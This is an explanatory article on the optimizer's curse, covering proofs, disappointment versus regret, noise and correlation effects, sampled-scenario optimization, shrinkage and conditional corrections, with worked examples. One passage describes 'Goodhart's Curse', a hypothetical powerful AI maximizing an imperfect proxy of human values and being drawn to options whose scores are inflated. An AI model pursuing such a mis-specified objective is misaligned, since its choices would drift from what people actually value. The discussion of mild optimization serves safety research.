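# The optimizer's curse and the real cost of optimizing less

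## What is the optimizer's curse?

The optimizer's curse is the statistical result that a decision maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value will, on average, get less than that estimate. This happens when the estimates are imperfect, even if none of them is biased high or low. It matters whenever people or programs choose the option with the highest score, such as an investment project, a website design or a share portfolio.

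*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), which gave the effect its name, provides the standard illustration. Three options each have a true value of zero. An analyst's estimates of them are independent draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is right on average, but the decision maker picks the option with the highest estimate, and the highest of three such draws averages 0.85. The decision maker therefore gets 0.85 less than expected, on average. The effect doesn't depend on the units or on the true values being zero. If three projects are each worth $10 million and the estimates have a standard deviation of $2 million, the highest estimate will average about $11.7 million.

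### Terms and proof

The *true value* of an option, written m, is what the option would deliver, or would deliver on average if the outcome depends partly on luck. Smith and Winkler describe it as the value that an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power would find (quoted in Ben-Haim 2019, *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*). The *estimate*, written V, is the value that an actual analysis assigns, such as a $50,000 consulting study when the full calculation would cost millions. The *error* is the estimate minus the true value. *Argmax* is the rule that picks the option with the highest estimate.

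Two further terms describe how a choice turns out. *Disappointment* is the estimate of the chosen option minus its true value. *Regret* is the true value of the best available option minus the true value of the chosen one. Suppose the three estimates in the example come out at −0.3, 0.4 and 1.1. Argmax picks the option at 1.1, and the disappointment is 1.1. The regret is zero, because no other option would have been any better. (Usage varies, and Ben-Haim's notes use "regret" for what most of this literature calls disappointment.)

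An estimate is *unbiased* if, for a given true value, its errors average out to zero. In symbols, E[V(i) | m] = m(i) for every option i, where E stands for the average over possible errors. Now hold the true values fixed, and let c be the option that argmax chooses and b the option that is truly best. Three facts are enough for the proof:

- V(c) is at least V(b), because c has the highest estimate of all.
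- V(b) averages m(b), because the estimates are unbiased.
- m(b) is at least m(c), because b is the best option.

Putting these in a row gives

E[V(c)] ≥ E[V(b)] = m(b) ≥ E[m(c)],

and so the average estimate of the chosen option is at least its average true value.

The proof does not assume normal distributions, independent errors or equally noisy estimates, and it uses unbiasedness only for the option that is truly best. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, add that the inequality is strict whenever there is some chance of choosing an option that is not the best. That condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the three-option example, no choice can be wrong, yet the gap between V(c) and V(b) produces the whole 0.85.

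An estimate is unbiased if, for a fixed true value, it equals that value on average. The decision maker has the reverse problem of guessing the true value from an estimate, so a set of unbiased estimates can still produce a biased result. In the example, an option with an estimate of 1.1 and an option with an estimate of −0.3 both have a true value of zero. High estimates there carry no information about value, although every one of them is unbiased.

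The curse is also separate from ordinary optimism, which adds to it. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö take four options with true values of zero and raise every estimate by 0.5. The average disappointment is then 1.53, of which 0.5 comes from the added optimism and 1.03, about two-thirds, comes from selection. If the estimates are biased low instead, the pessimism can cancel the effect of selection, so the theorem does not imply that forecasters in every field will be disappointed.

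Earlier theory covered only errors that are random noise, as Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) point out in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. A common remedy for noise is to choose with one model and evaluate the choice with another, fitted to separate data, so that the evaluator's errors are unrelated to the choice. This fails when both models share a mistake, for example because each fits a straight line to a curved relationship. To see how bad the problem could get, they simulated assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no assignment could beat a random one on employment. The usual evaluation, which uses the predictive model to fill in unobserved outcomes, still reported gains of around 60%. The simulation shows that an accurate and stable model gives no protection by itself, but it does not show that real matching schemes fail. After seeing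 the critique, the team behind one such scheme produced estimates of its gains that do not depend on a predictive model.

### Overestimate and regret

Disappointment has two parts. Adding and subtracting the true value of the best option gives

V(c) − m(c) = [V(c) − m(b)] + [m(b) − m(c)].

The bracket V(c) − m(b) is the *overestimate of the best available value*, the amount by which the winning estimate exceeds the true value of the best option. The bracket m(b) − m(c) is regret, which is never negative. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) derives this identity for A/B tests, which are experiments that compare versions of a product or policy on randomly assigned groups. The overestimate can be negative in a particular case, but its average cannot be if the estimates are unbiased. The paper gets this from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a maximum is at least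 the maximum of the averages.

The two parts, disappointment and regret, can move in opposite directions. Suppose two options have true values that differ by d, and their estimates have independent bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of one. The average disappointment is e^(−d²/4)/√π. The average regret is d times the chance that the worse option gets the higher estimate.

| Gap between true values (d) | Chance of picking the worse option | Disappointment | Overestimate of best value | Regret |
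|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none is worse | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 1 | 24% | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

As the gap grows from zero to one, disappointment falls while regret rises from zero to 0.24. Both become small when the gap is wide, because the chooser nearly always picks the better option. With three options, disappointment also falls and regret rises as the true values move apart. In a correction to their original paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) report that average disappointment falls from 0.85 when the true values are all equal to 0.54 when they are one standard deviation apart. At that spacing, the chooser finds the best option only 73% of the time. Each miss loses at least one unit of true value, so average regret rises from zero to at least 0.27. Smith and Winkler called equal true values "in a sense, the worst possible case".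 That is right for disappointment, but regret is lowest when the true values are equal.

The distinction matters in practice because the two parts have different remedies. Regret depends only on which option the chooser picks. Subtracting 0.85 from every estimate in the three-option example would remove the average disappointment without changing any choice. That would help someone drawing up a budget but not someone who wanted a better option. In a blog post called *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman (2026) similarly argues that the problem is an overly optimistic forecast of what the choice will yield, and that the choice itself may be sensible.

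In simulations, Berman and colleagues found that the best correction does indeed depend on the target. They looked at experiments in which the treatments differed by a fifth of a standard deviation of the outcome:

- For predicting how the selected treatment would perform, the least biased method was cross-fitting, which selects on one part of the data and evaluates on another.
- For estimating the value of the truly best treatment, it was a bootstrap correction, which gauges the bias by repeatedly resampling the data.
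- For keeping regret low, the plain uncorrected averages did best, since they put all the data into finding the winner.

These results come from particular simulated settings, and the ranking of methods changed with the size of the differences. Still, they suggest that less disappointment doesn't necessarily mean better decisions.

### Where the name comes from

Researchers described the effect before it was called the optimizer's curse. The Experimental Economics Center (2006) traces the underlying mathematics to 1971 work by Capen, Clapp and Campbell on bidding for oil leases. In 1974, Brown wrote about an apparent bias in revenue estimates for investment projects. In 1984, Harrison and March introduced the term "postdecision surprise" for the gap between what a decision maker expected and what happened.

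Smith and Winkler named the optimizer's curse in 2006, in the journal *Management Science*. They argued that decision analysts, who recommend the option with the highest estimated value, had not properly understood it. They also suggested that repeated disappointment with the results might be one reason managers distrust such analyses. Rogard, Lu and Gelman independently reached much the same result in a 2007 paper on decision trees, which involve many small decisions rather than one large one. If an analyst picks the better-looking of two actions at each branch and then averages the estimates for the chosen actions, the estimated value of the whole tree comes out too high. Gelman says other work has cited that paper three times in about twenty years, which he attributes partly to its dry title.

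### Related effects

The optimizer's curse overlaps with several better-known ideas, and writers sometimes use their names for it. Berman and colleagues and Bastani and colleagues, for example, both call it the "winner's curse". That term originally described auctions in which several bidders estimate the value of the same object and the winner tends to be whoever overestimated it most. The optimizer's curse can arise without rivals or a price, when one person chooses among options using estimates of their value. Thaler (1988) describes an auction experiment in which subjects bid for jars worth $8.00 each. Their guesses of the value averaged only $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01.

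*Regression to the mean* is the tendency of anything with an extreme measurement, high or low, to be less extreme when measured again. The optimizer's curse is the case where someone searches for the highest measurement, takes it at face value, and so tends to overestimate what they chose.

*Overfitting* is the tendency of a statistical model to match the quirks of its training data and so do worse on new data. Its structure is similar to that of the optimizer's curse, with the model's possible settings as the options and the fit to the training data as the estimate. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, describe overfitting and the optimizer's curse as intimately related. When a program picks the decision with the lowest average cost in a sample, that average tends to understate the decision's later cost. The optimizer's curse also applies to choices that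 involve no model fitting, such as a committee ranking proposals by hand.

*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to the law, aiming at a measure breaks its connection with what people care about. A LessWrong article gives the example of IBM, which once paid programmers by the line of code. Such a policy would weaken any link between lines written and work done. The optimizer's curse can arise even when nobody games the measure and it is still as good as before.

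Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, combined the last of these ideas with the optimizer's curse under the name "Goodhart's Curse". He was concerned about a powerful AI system that maximizes an imperfect formal version of human values. According to the LessWrong article, the search for very high scores would tend to lead to options whose scores are too high, and a wider search would find more of them. The exact conditions for this remain unsettled, by the article's account. It includes a counterexample in which a score and the true value follow a joint bell curve with positive correlation. The top-scoring option is then worse than its score suggests, but it is still the best one to pick.

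One response the article mentions is *mild optimization*, meaning any rule that deliberately stops short of the highest estimate. For instance, a *quantilizer* draws at random from a top fraction of the ranked options. The obvious objection is that such a rule gives up value. A model can estimate this loss by comparing the estimate of the option the rule picks with the highest estimate, but the optimizer's curse inflates the highest estimate.

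In the three-option example, picking at random instead of using argmax would lower the estimated value of the chosen option by 0.85 on average, but would lose no true value. With two options whose true values differ by one standard deviation, picking at random lowers the estimated value by 0.70 and the true value by only 0.26. Nobody would recommend a rule as crude as random choice, and errors outside these examples may be less regular. If the top estimate is inflated, does giving up that option generally lose less true value than the estimates suggest?

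## How large is the overestimate, and what makes it grow?

The true value a mild optimizer gives up depends partly on how inflated the top estimate is. In the three-option example, the inflation averaged 0.85 standard deviations. That figure is for three equally good options with independent, equally noisy, bell-curve errors, and changing any of those conditions changes it, sometimes by a lot.

### The number of options

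Suppose again that every option has the same true value. Argmax then picks the option with the highest error, and that error is the disappointment. A single bell-curve error has a 97.7% chance of staying below two standard deviations, so the chance that 100 independent errors all stay below that level is 0.977^100, or about 10%. With 100 options, there is therefore about a 90% chance that the chosen estimate is too high by two standard deviations or more.

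If F(y) is the chance that one error is below y, then F(y)ⁿ is the chance that all n errors are. Grossmann (2022) uses this formula in *Distribution of the maximum of random variables* to compute the average highest error numerically for 1,000 options. The average is 3.24 standard deviations, and the highest error lies between 2.68 and 4.05 in 95% of cases. The table gives the average for other numbers of options, next to a popular approximation, the square root of 2 ln n (where ln is the natural logarithm).

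| Number of options (n) | Average highest error, in standard deviations | √(2 ln n) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 |
| 1 million | 4.86 | 5.26 |
| 1 billion | 6.09 | 6.44 |

*Calculating the expected range of normal samples* gives 5.015 as the average distance between the highest and lowest of 100 draws, and the figure for 100 options is half of that. The last three rows come from *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014), which advises against using the square-root approximation unless n, the number of options, is "fantastically large". At 500 options, the approximation gives 3.53, but the correct value is 3.04. The paper suggests instead using the level that a single error would exceed with probability 0.56/n, which gives 3.06.

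The square-root formula does get the general pattern right, which is that the overestimate grows very slowly with the number of options. Going from 10 options to 100 adds about one standard deviation, and going from a million to a billion adds only 1.2. The overestimate is proportional to the standard deviation of the errors, so better estimates can help more than a shorter list. With 1,000 equally good options, halving that standard deviation reduces the overestimate about as much as cutting the list to 12.

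All of this assumes bell-curve errors, and when that assumption fails, the predicted overestimate can be too large or too small. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) looks at picking the best of several machine-learning candidates by their test scores. In three pools of eight candidates, the bell-curve model predicted that the winner's score would be 7.6 to 7.9 percentage points too high, but the real figure was 2.1 to 2.4. The prediction was impossible because every candidate was more than 95% accurate, so none could score more than five points too high without exceeding 100%.

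Heavy-tailed errors have the opposite effect. DasGupta's paper also covers the Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve in the middle but has tails so heavy that it has no average. If half of all errors are within one unit of zero, the median of the highest error is about 4.7 units for 10 options and 459 for 1,000, so it grows roughly in proportion to the number of options.

### The spread of true values

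Real options are rarely all equally good. Smith and Winkler tested the effect of this with three options whose true values are −Δ, 0 and +Δ, so that neighbors are Δ apart and the best and worst are 2Δ apart. The errors are independent and have a standard deviation of one. These are some of the figures from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction:

| Separation (Δ) | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the option at +Δ |
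|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% (all are equal) |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 1.6 | 0.32 | 87% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 98% |

The 2006 paper originally understated disappointment by a wide margin because of a simulation error, which Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants noticed. It gave 0.22 at a separation of 1.0 and 0.00 at 3.0. At a separation of 2.0, the correct figure is 0.21, about four times what the paper first gave. The wrong figures make the curse seem to nearly vanish once options differ by a couple of standard deviations, and they still circulate, for example in Ben-Haim's 2019 lecture notes.

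More accurate estimates reduce the average disappointment both by shrinking the errors and by increasing the separation, which is measured in units of the estimates' standard deviation. Suppose three projects are worth $9 million, $10 million and $11 million, and the errors have a standard deviation of $2.5 million. The separation is 0.4, and the average disappointment is 0.78 × $2.5 million, or $1.95 million. Halving the standard deviation doubles the separation to 0.8, where Smith and Winkler's figure is 0.63. The average disappointment falls to 0.63 × $1.25 million, or $0.79 million, about 40% of what it was.

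Spread also limits the effect of a long list. If 97 options are added to the original three, all of them ten standard deviations worse, the disappointment stays at 0.85 because none of the added options has a realistic chance of being chosen. Adding one option that is five standard deviations better than the rest would bring the disappointment close to zero. The figures in the first table therefore apply to the number of options with a realistic chance of being chosen, which may be much smaller than the number considered.

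### Correlated errors

Estimates of different options often share inputs. Smith and Winkler give the example of several plans for developing an oil field, all based on one estimate of how much oil is there. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks better than it is.

The size of the overestimate depends on how the errors in the estimates are related. In one example, two options have equal true values, and each estimate is equally likely to be one unit too high or one unit too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the winning estimate is too high by half a unit on average (0.75 − 0.25). If the errors are always the same, the winning estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, so the average overestimate is zero. If the errors are always opposite, one estimate is always too high, so the average overestimate is a full unit.

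With bell-curve errors there is a simple formula. Suppose the true values are equal, each error has a standard deviation of one, and every pair of errors has the same correlation r, between zero and one. Each error can then be written as

error of option i = √r × S + √(1 − r) × Uᵢ,

where S is common to all the options, Uᵢ belongs to option i alone, and all of these are independent with a standard deviation of one. The common part raises or lowers every estimate equally, so it has no influence on which one comes out on top, and it averages zero. Only the separate parts contribute to selection. The average disappointment is therefore √(1 − r) times the figure for independent errors. For ten options it falls from 1.54 to 1.09 at a correlation of 0.5, and to 0.49 at a correlation of 0.9.

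An error shared by all the options can still be large, and the owner of the oil field may be badly disappointed. But choosing among the plans didn't cause that disappointment, and picking a different plan wouldn't have avoided it. (For the same reason, a shared error cancels out of the modeled cost of mild optimization, which is a difference between two estimates.)

Benchmark tests of AI models are a common case of shared ingredients, because an easy set of questions raises every model's score. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* includes a test of eight configurations on the same 64 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark for language models. On average, the winner's score was 3.09 percentage points above its true accuracy. The paper's theoretical ceiling on this overestimate, calculated from the variances of the scores, was 14.86 points.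 The winner's true accuracy was only 0.44 points below that of the best configuration, so the disappointment was about seven times the regret. Choosing a configuration by this test would have lost little accuracy, even though the published score would have been misleading.

### Unequal noise

When some estimates are noisier than others, argmax picks the noisy ones too often. For example, if ten options have equal true values, and the standard deviation of the error is one for nine of them and three for the tenth, argmax picks the tenth about 31% of the time. It would pick the tenth 10% of the time if all ten estimates were equally noisy.

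This can also lead to worse decisions. Suppose a company knows that a routine project is worth exactly 1, and compares it with a novel project that is really worth 0. If the estimate of the novel project has a standard deviation of one, the company wrongly picks it 16% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.24. With a standard deviation of three, the company picks it 37% of the time, and the average disappointment is 1.13. The regret rises from 0.16 to 0.37. The estimate is unbiased in both cases, but the company picks the novel project more often when it knows less about it.

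Predictive models are often more accurate for some decisions than others because their data is uneven. A model is usually least reliable about the prices, designs or treatments with the fewest past examples, and a search for the highest prediction can easily select one of these. Bastani and colleagues argue that ordinary linear regression has this problem when there are many variables. They also construct a simple case with a single treatment variable and randomly assigned historical treatments. The model is accurate on average, stable and calibrated, yet the treatment with the highest prediction has a true outcome of zero, so none of the predicted benefit is real. The errors in this case are systematic, unlike the random noise in the company example. But the cause is similar, because optimization selects a decision for which the model is much less accurate than its average accuracy suggests.

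### Optimizing over sampled scenarios

The options so far have formed a short list, but a planning problem may have infinitely many, such as every way of dividing new capacity among the links of a telephone network. The true cost of each option is an average over uncertain future conditions. One such network problem has about 10⁷⁰ possible combinations of demand, too many to calculate that average exactly. The usual approach, *sample average approximation*, is to draw n scenarios at random and find the decision with the lowest average cost across them.

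For any decision fixed in advance, the average over random scenarios is an unbiased estimate of its true cost. The optimizer's curse therefore applies, except that the aim is now to minimize cost, so the winning figure tends to be too low. Let z* be the lowest true cost that any decision achieves, and let zₙ be the lowest average cost in a sample of n scenarios. The earlier proof carries over, because zₙ is never higher than the sampled cost of the truly best decision, which averages z*. Hence

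E[zₙ] ≤ z*.

This is Jensen's inequality again, with a minimum in place of a maximum. Mak, Morton and Wood (1999), in *Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs*, point out that it holds under weak assumptions, even when the costs are not smooth or convex and some decisions are restricted to whole numbers. They attribute the bias to "inside information", because the solver optimizes only for the scenarios in its sample, while a real planner has to prepare for every possible future.

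Mak and colleagues also prove that the average bias never grows as the sample gets larger. Three scenarios, for example, make three different pairs, and the average cost of a decision over all three scenarios equals the average of its three pair averages. Choosing a separate decision for each pair does at least as well as using one decision for all of them. So the optimal cost computed from two scenarios is, on average, no higher than the one computed from three, and its bias is at least as large. The same argument works for any n and n + 1.

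Bayraksan and Morton (2009), in *Assessing Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs via Sampling*, give an example where the bias is easy to calculate. The decision x is any number from −1 to 1, and the cost is x times a random quantity that follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Every decision therefore has a true cost of zero. In a sample, the random quantity will average above or below zero, and the solver picks x = −1 if it is above and x = 1 if it is below. The apparent cost of the chosen decision averages −0.80/√n, which is −0.80 with one scenario, −0.40 with four and −0.08 with 100. Though x can take infinitely many values, the solver picks only the two extremes, whose errors are opposites. The figure of 0.80 is therefore the 0.56 for two independent options multiplied by √2, as the correlation formula gives for r = −1.

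The bias in this example shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many scenarios. Bayraksan and Morton say that this slow rate is common when a problem has several optimal solutions, and that problems with many optimal or nearly optimal solutions are widespread. This fits Smith and Winkler's results, in which disappointment was highest when the options were close in value. The example also requires limits on x. If x could be any number, the solver would push it toward infinity and report an infinitely low cost, however large the sample.

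### Scoring on a separate sample

Separate data can reveal the bias here too. The planner chooses a decision using one set of scenarios, then calculates the decision's average cost on fresh ones, which gives an unbiased estimate of its true cost.

Mak and colleagues did this for four planning problems. For the telephone network, they solved 30 sampled problems of 1,000 scenarios each, and the lowest costs averaged 9.22. They then averaged the 30 solutions to get a candidate decision, which cost 9.98 when tested on 100,000 fresh scenarios. The gap of 0.76 is about 8% of the cost. Apart from sampling error, the true optimum lies between the two figures, so the gap includes both the amount by which the sampled costs fall below the optimum and any regret from using a decision that isn't quite the best. The test puts a limit on the two together but can't separate them.

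The other three problems had much smaller gaps, even with only 25 scenarios per sample. The gap was about 0.1% of the cost for an electricity planning model and 0.4% for a trucking model. For a vehicle allocation model, the fresh cost was slightly lower than the sampled one, which can happen by chance because both figures are estimates. So a problem can be large and complicated without producing a large bias.

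When data are scarce, holding some back for testing hurts the decision, which then rests on fewer observations. *Cross-validation* reduces this problem by splitting the data into parts and using each in turn as the test set. Each trial decision still uses less data than the final one, so it tends to be worse. In a portfolio problem with 40 dimensions and 100 observations, Iyengar and colleagues found that the usual sample average underestimated the cost and five-fold cross-validation overestimated it. Leaving out one observation at a time was more accurate, but required solving the problem another 100 times.

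*Debiasing In-Sample Policy Performance for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization* (2021) reports more extreme results. In one example, scoring the decision on the data that produced it gave an error of more than 500% when the data were noisiest. Cross-validation erred in the other direction and made the decision look worse than doing nothing. Problems like these are one reason researchers have developed formulas that correct the bias while using all the data.

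A separate sample no longer gives an unbiased estimate once someone uses it to choose a decision. If an analyst scores 100 candidate decisions on the same fresh scenarios and keeps the one with the lowest estimated cost, that estimate will be too low on average, because it was again selected for being the lowest of many noisy estimates. An unbiased estimate for the chosen decision would require a third sample.

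## Can the estimates be corrected before choosing?

Testing a chosen option on separate data gives an estimate of its value without the bias from selection. Correcting the estimates before choosing can also change which option the decision maker picks. Smith and Winkler recommend doing this with Bayesian methods, which they call "disciplined skepticism". The decision maker treats each estimate as evidence about an option's true value and combines it with prior knowledge about similar options.

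### Shrinkage

A *prior* is a probability distribution for an option's value before anyone analyzes it. Suppose past projects of a certain kind were worth 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. A new project of that kind then has a prior mean of 5 and a prior variance (the standard deviation squared) of 4. The *noise variance* is the variance of an estimate's error, so it is larger for rougher estimates.

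If true values and errors both follow bell curves, the average true value of an option, given its estimate, is its *posterior mean*:

posterior mean = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior mean,

where w = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + noise variance).

This correction is called *shrinkage*. It pulls an estimate toward the average of comparable options, and it pulls noisier estimates further. A very accurate estimate hardly moves because its w is close to one, while a very rough one has a w close to zero and ends up near the prior mean.

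Now suppose a company compares two new projects using this prior:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 10 | 8 |
| Standard deviation of the error | 3 | 1 |
| w | 4 ÷ (4 + 9) = 0.31 | 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.80 |
| Posterior mean | 6.5 | 7.4 |

If we choose the project with the highest original estimate, we pick A, but B has the higher posterior mean. There is still about a 32% chance that A is the better project.

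The order changes here only because one estimate is noisier than the other. If all the options have the same prior and noise variance, they have the same w, so shrinkage lowers the estimates above the prior mean and raises those below it without changing the ranking.

When some estimates are noisier than others, correcting them can have a large effect on which option is chosen. Suppose the true values of ten options follow the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of one. The errors have a standard deviation of one for nine options and three for the tenth. Choosing the highest original estimate selects the tenth option about 26% of the time, but choosing the highest posterior mean selects it only about 2% of the time. The tenth option is actually the best 10% of the time, but its estimate is so noisy that it rarely gives good evidence of this.

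Choosing the highest posterior mean leaves no expected disappointment, provided that the prior and the noise variances are right. To see why, let V stand for the whole set of estimates and c for the option with the highest posterior mean. Once the estimates are in, c is a particular option, and its average true value is its posterior mean by definition:

E[m(c) | V] = posterior mean of c.

Unlike an unbiased estimate, the posterior mean is right on average for any given set of estimates, which is what the decision maker knows. It is therefore also right on average across all possible sets of estimates.

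For example, suppose there are three options whose true values and errors all have a standard deviation of one, and the prior mean is zero. The highest estimate averages 1.20, but the option with that estimate is worth only 0.60 on average. Shrinkage halves every estimate, so the corrected figure also averages 0.60. The best of the three options is worth 0.85 on average, so the average regret is 0.25. Shrinkage doesn't reduce the regret, because it doesn't change which option is chosen when the estimates are equally noisy.

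The guarantee applies to the average over many decisions, not to each one. If all three options happen to be worth zero, halving the estimates still leaves an average disappointment of 0.42. Decisions with an exceptionally good option offset this, because shrinkage lowers that option's estimate too much.

Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, called the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward". One reader objected that it only produces new estimates, which could suffer from the same problem. The objection applies only if the prior or the noise variances are wrong, because choosing the highest corrected estimate then favors options whose corrections are too small. For example, if the company wrongly believed that option A's error had a standard deviation of one, A's posterior mean would be 9.0, and the company would pick A after all.

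### Learning the prior from the options

Someone without a record of past projects can sometimes learn the prior from the options themselves. A *hierarchical model* treats the true values as draws from a common distribution and uses all the estimates to infer that distribution. Estimates vary partly because the true values differ and partly because of noise. Subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the estimates therefore gives an estimate of the prior variance.

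Another reader of Muehlhauser's article made up an example that works well as a test. Ten boxes contain gold coins, and each is labeled with an estimate of how many. One label says 50 and has no error. The other nine boxes each contain 45 coins, and the reader made each of their labels by simulating a roll of two 20-sided dice and adding the difference between them to 45. These labels came out as 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Argmax picks the box marked 60, which contains five fewer coins than the box marked 50.

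The nine noisy labels average 48.6 and have a variance of 71.5. The dice account for 66.5 of that, which leaves 5 for real differences between the boxes. This makes w about 0.07, so the posterior mean of the box marked 60 is 49.4. The chooser would correctly pick the box marked 50 without knowing that the others contain 45.

But nine boxes are not many to learn from. If the labels' variance had happened to be 100, w would have been 0.34, and the box marked 60 would have won with a posterior mean of about 52.4. Berman and colleagues point out that the estimated prior variance is unreliable when there are few options, and that shrinkage can pull an option down too far if it really is much better than the rest.

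Smith and Winkler use a hierarchical model, and so does Rogard, Lu and Gelman's 2007 paper on decision trees, as Gelman notes in his 2026 post. If the two actions at each branch of a tree are equally good and their errors have a standard deviation of one, the estimated value of the whole tree is 0.56 too high, however many branches it has. But a large tree provides many pairs of estimates from which to learn the prior.

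The 2007 paper's other proposal is the *parametric bootstrap*. An analyst fits a model to the data, uses it to simulate new data sets with known true values, and chooses in the same way in each. The analyst then subtracts the average overestimate in the simulations from the original figure.

### Correcting only the winner's estimate

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) corrects the winning estimate without using a prior. An option wins only if its estimate is above the runner-up's, so the possible winning estimates follow a bell curve with everything below the runner-up's estimate cut off. The corrected estimate is the true value for which the actual winning estimate would be the median of this cut-off curve. It is equally likely to be too high or too low, whatever the true values are.

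The size of the correction depends on how far the chosen option's estimate exceeds the runner-up's. The table shows the correction when the errors are independent with a standard deviation of one and the runner-up's estimate is zero.

| Winning estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3.00 |
| 2.0 | 1.97 |
| 1.0 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | −0.57 |
| 0.2 | −3.1 |

A clear winner needs almost no correction, but the correction for a narrow winner can be far too large. To prevent this, Andrews and colleagues recommend a hybrid method for most purposes. It calculates a range around the winning estimate that is wide enough to contain the true value at least 99.5% of the time, even after selection, and keeps the corrected estimate within that range.

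They apply these methods to JOBSTART, a training program for high-school dropouts that researchers tested at 13 American sites in the 1980s. Twelve sites showed no significant effect on earnings. At the other, in San Jose, participants earned over $6,500 more than the control group in the third and fourth years. The US Department of Labor then sponsored a trial of the San Jose approach at 12 new sites, where the estimated effect was a $1,135 reduction in earnings, not significantly different from zero.

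This seems like a classic case of the optimizer's curse. In simulations based on the JOBSTART data, the winning site's estimate was typically almost $2,000 too high. But San Jose had won so clearly that the conditional and hybrid corrections changed its estimate by no more than $3. Even after correction, the original results were incompatible with those from the new sites. Andrews and colleagues conclude that the program's effects really did differ between the sites, perhaps because San Jose had unusually close links with local employers. (They had to reconstruct the original standard errors, which the JOBSTART report did not give.)

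Shrinkage would have reduced the San Jose estimate much more. Andrews and colleagues calculate that the true effects varied only about half as much as the estimates, so a bell-curve prior fitted to the 13 sites would pull San Jose's estimate a long way toward the others. Conditional inference gives a median-unbiased estimate even if San Jose is unlike any other site, while shrinkage gives the best average accuracy if San Jose's true effect comes from the same bell curve as the rest. We can't tell from the second trial which method came closer to the true effect in San Jose, because that trial took place elsewhere.

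A second application is choosing neighborhoods where poor children seem likely to do well as adults. Andrews and colleagues selected the most promising neighborhoods in the 50 largest US commuting zones (areas where people live and work) and compared them with the neighborhoods where families with housing vouchers lived. The uncorrected estimates implied that growing up in the selected neighborhoods was associated with an adult income 12.25 percentile points higher. The hybrid method reduced this to 10.27 points and the conditional method to 8.19. The corrections also widened the 95% confidence intervals, from 1.13 points to 3.58 with the hybrid method and 21.46 with the conditional one.

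In simulations based on the same data, shrinkage with a bell-curve prior reduced the bias but did not remove it, because the real distribution of effects was not a bell curve. The ranges it gave for the true value were also far too narrow in some commuting zones. They contained the true value from 1% to over 80% of the time, depending on the zone.

### Correcting the cost of a calculated plan

Iyengar and colleagues study decisions that a program calculates from data, such as how to divide money among 40 assets. Their *Optimizer's Information Criterion* uses a formula to estimate how much better a decision performs on the sample than on new data, and corrects the estimate by that amount. It extends the Akaike information criterion, which statisticians use to compare models while correcting for the way extra parameters improve the fit to existing data.

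In a simple example of this bias, the decision is a single number, and its loss is the squared distance to a random quantity with a variance of one. The best decision for a sample of ten observations is their average. Its loss averages 0.9 in the sample but 1.1 on new data, so the correction is to add 0.2, or 2/n for n observations.

This type of correction can also improve the decision. In the 40-asset problem, Iyengar and colleagues use a setting that controls how cautious the portfolio is. The sample cost is always lowest with no caution, because that portfolio is chosen to minimize it. The true cost was lowest at a setting of one, and the corrected costs were accurate enough to identify that setting.

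The criterion gave results similar to leave-one-out cross-validation without solving the problem repeatedly. But unlike cross-validation, it requires the analyst to know the cost function and how the decision depends on the data. The method is also designed to remove bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In the previous section's example of a solver that jumps between −1 and 1, the bias shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n.

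### Choosing a correction

Berman and colleagues compared the corrections in simulated experiments with two treatments and between 20 and 100 participants, and no method did best on all seven of their measures. One measure was regret. The other six were the average bias, the average squared error and how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true value, each calculated for both disappointment and the overestimate of the best available value.

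The table shows which methods they recommend for reducing average bias and regret, including for the earlier case where the treatments differ by 0.2. Differences between treatments are in standard deviations of the outcome.

| True difference | Disappointment | Overestimate of best value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | All the same |
| 0.2 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | No correction |
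| 0.5 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | No correction |
| 0.8 | No correction | No correction | No correction |

Removing bias usually makes the estimate more variable. A company that tests a new web page against its current one may then find the corrected result too uncertain to justify switching, even though the new page is better. Splitting the data can make the choice itself worse. When Andrews and colleagues simulated using half the JOBSTART data to pick a site and the other half to evaluate it, the average benefit at the chosen site fell by over 25%.

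The table is also hard to use because the right method depends on the true difference between the treatments, which is what the experiment is meant to estimate. A company that has run hundreds of similar tests will have a prior, meaning a good idea of how large the difference is likely to be.

### Where does the prior come from?

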